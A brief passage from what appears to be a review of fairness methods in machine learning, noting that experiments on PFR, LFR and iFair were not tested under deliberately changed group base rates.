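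Lahoti and colleagues did not shift the base rates in any of their PFR experiments. Their synthetic data had nearly equal base rates (51% and 48%), which made it easy to equalise both error rates and positive rates. Parikh and colleagues tested LFR but not iFair or PFR, and no published study appears to have tested either of these pairwise methods under deliberately changed base rates.
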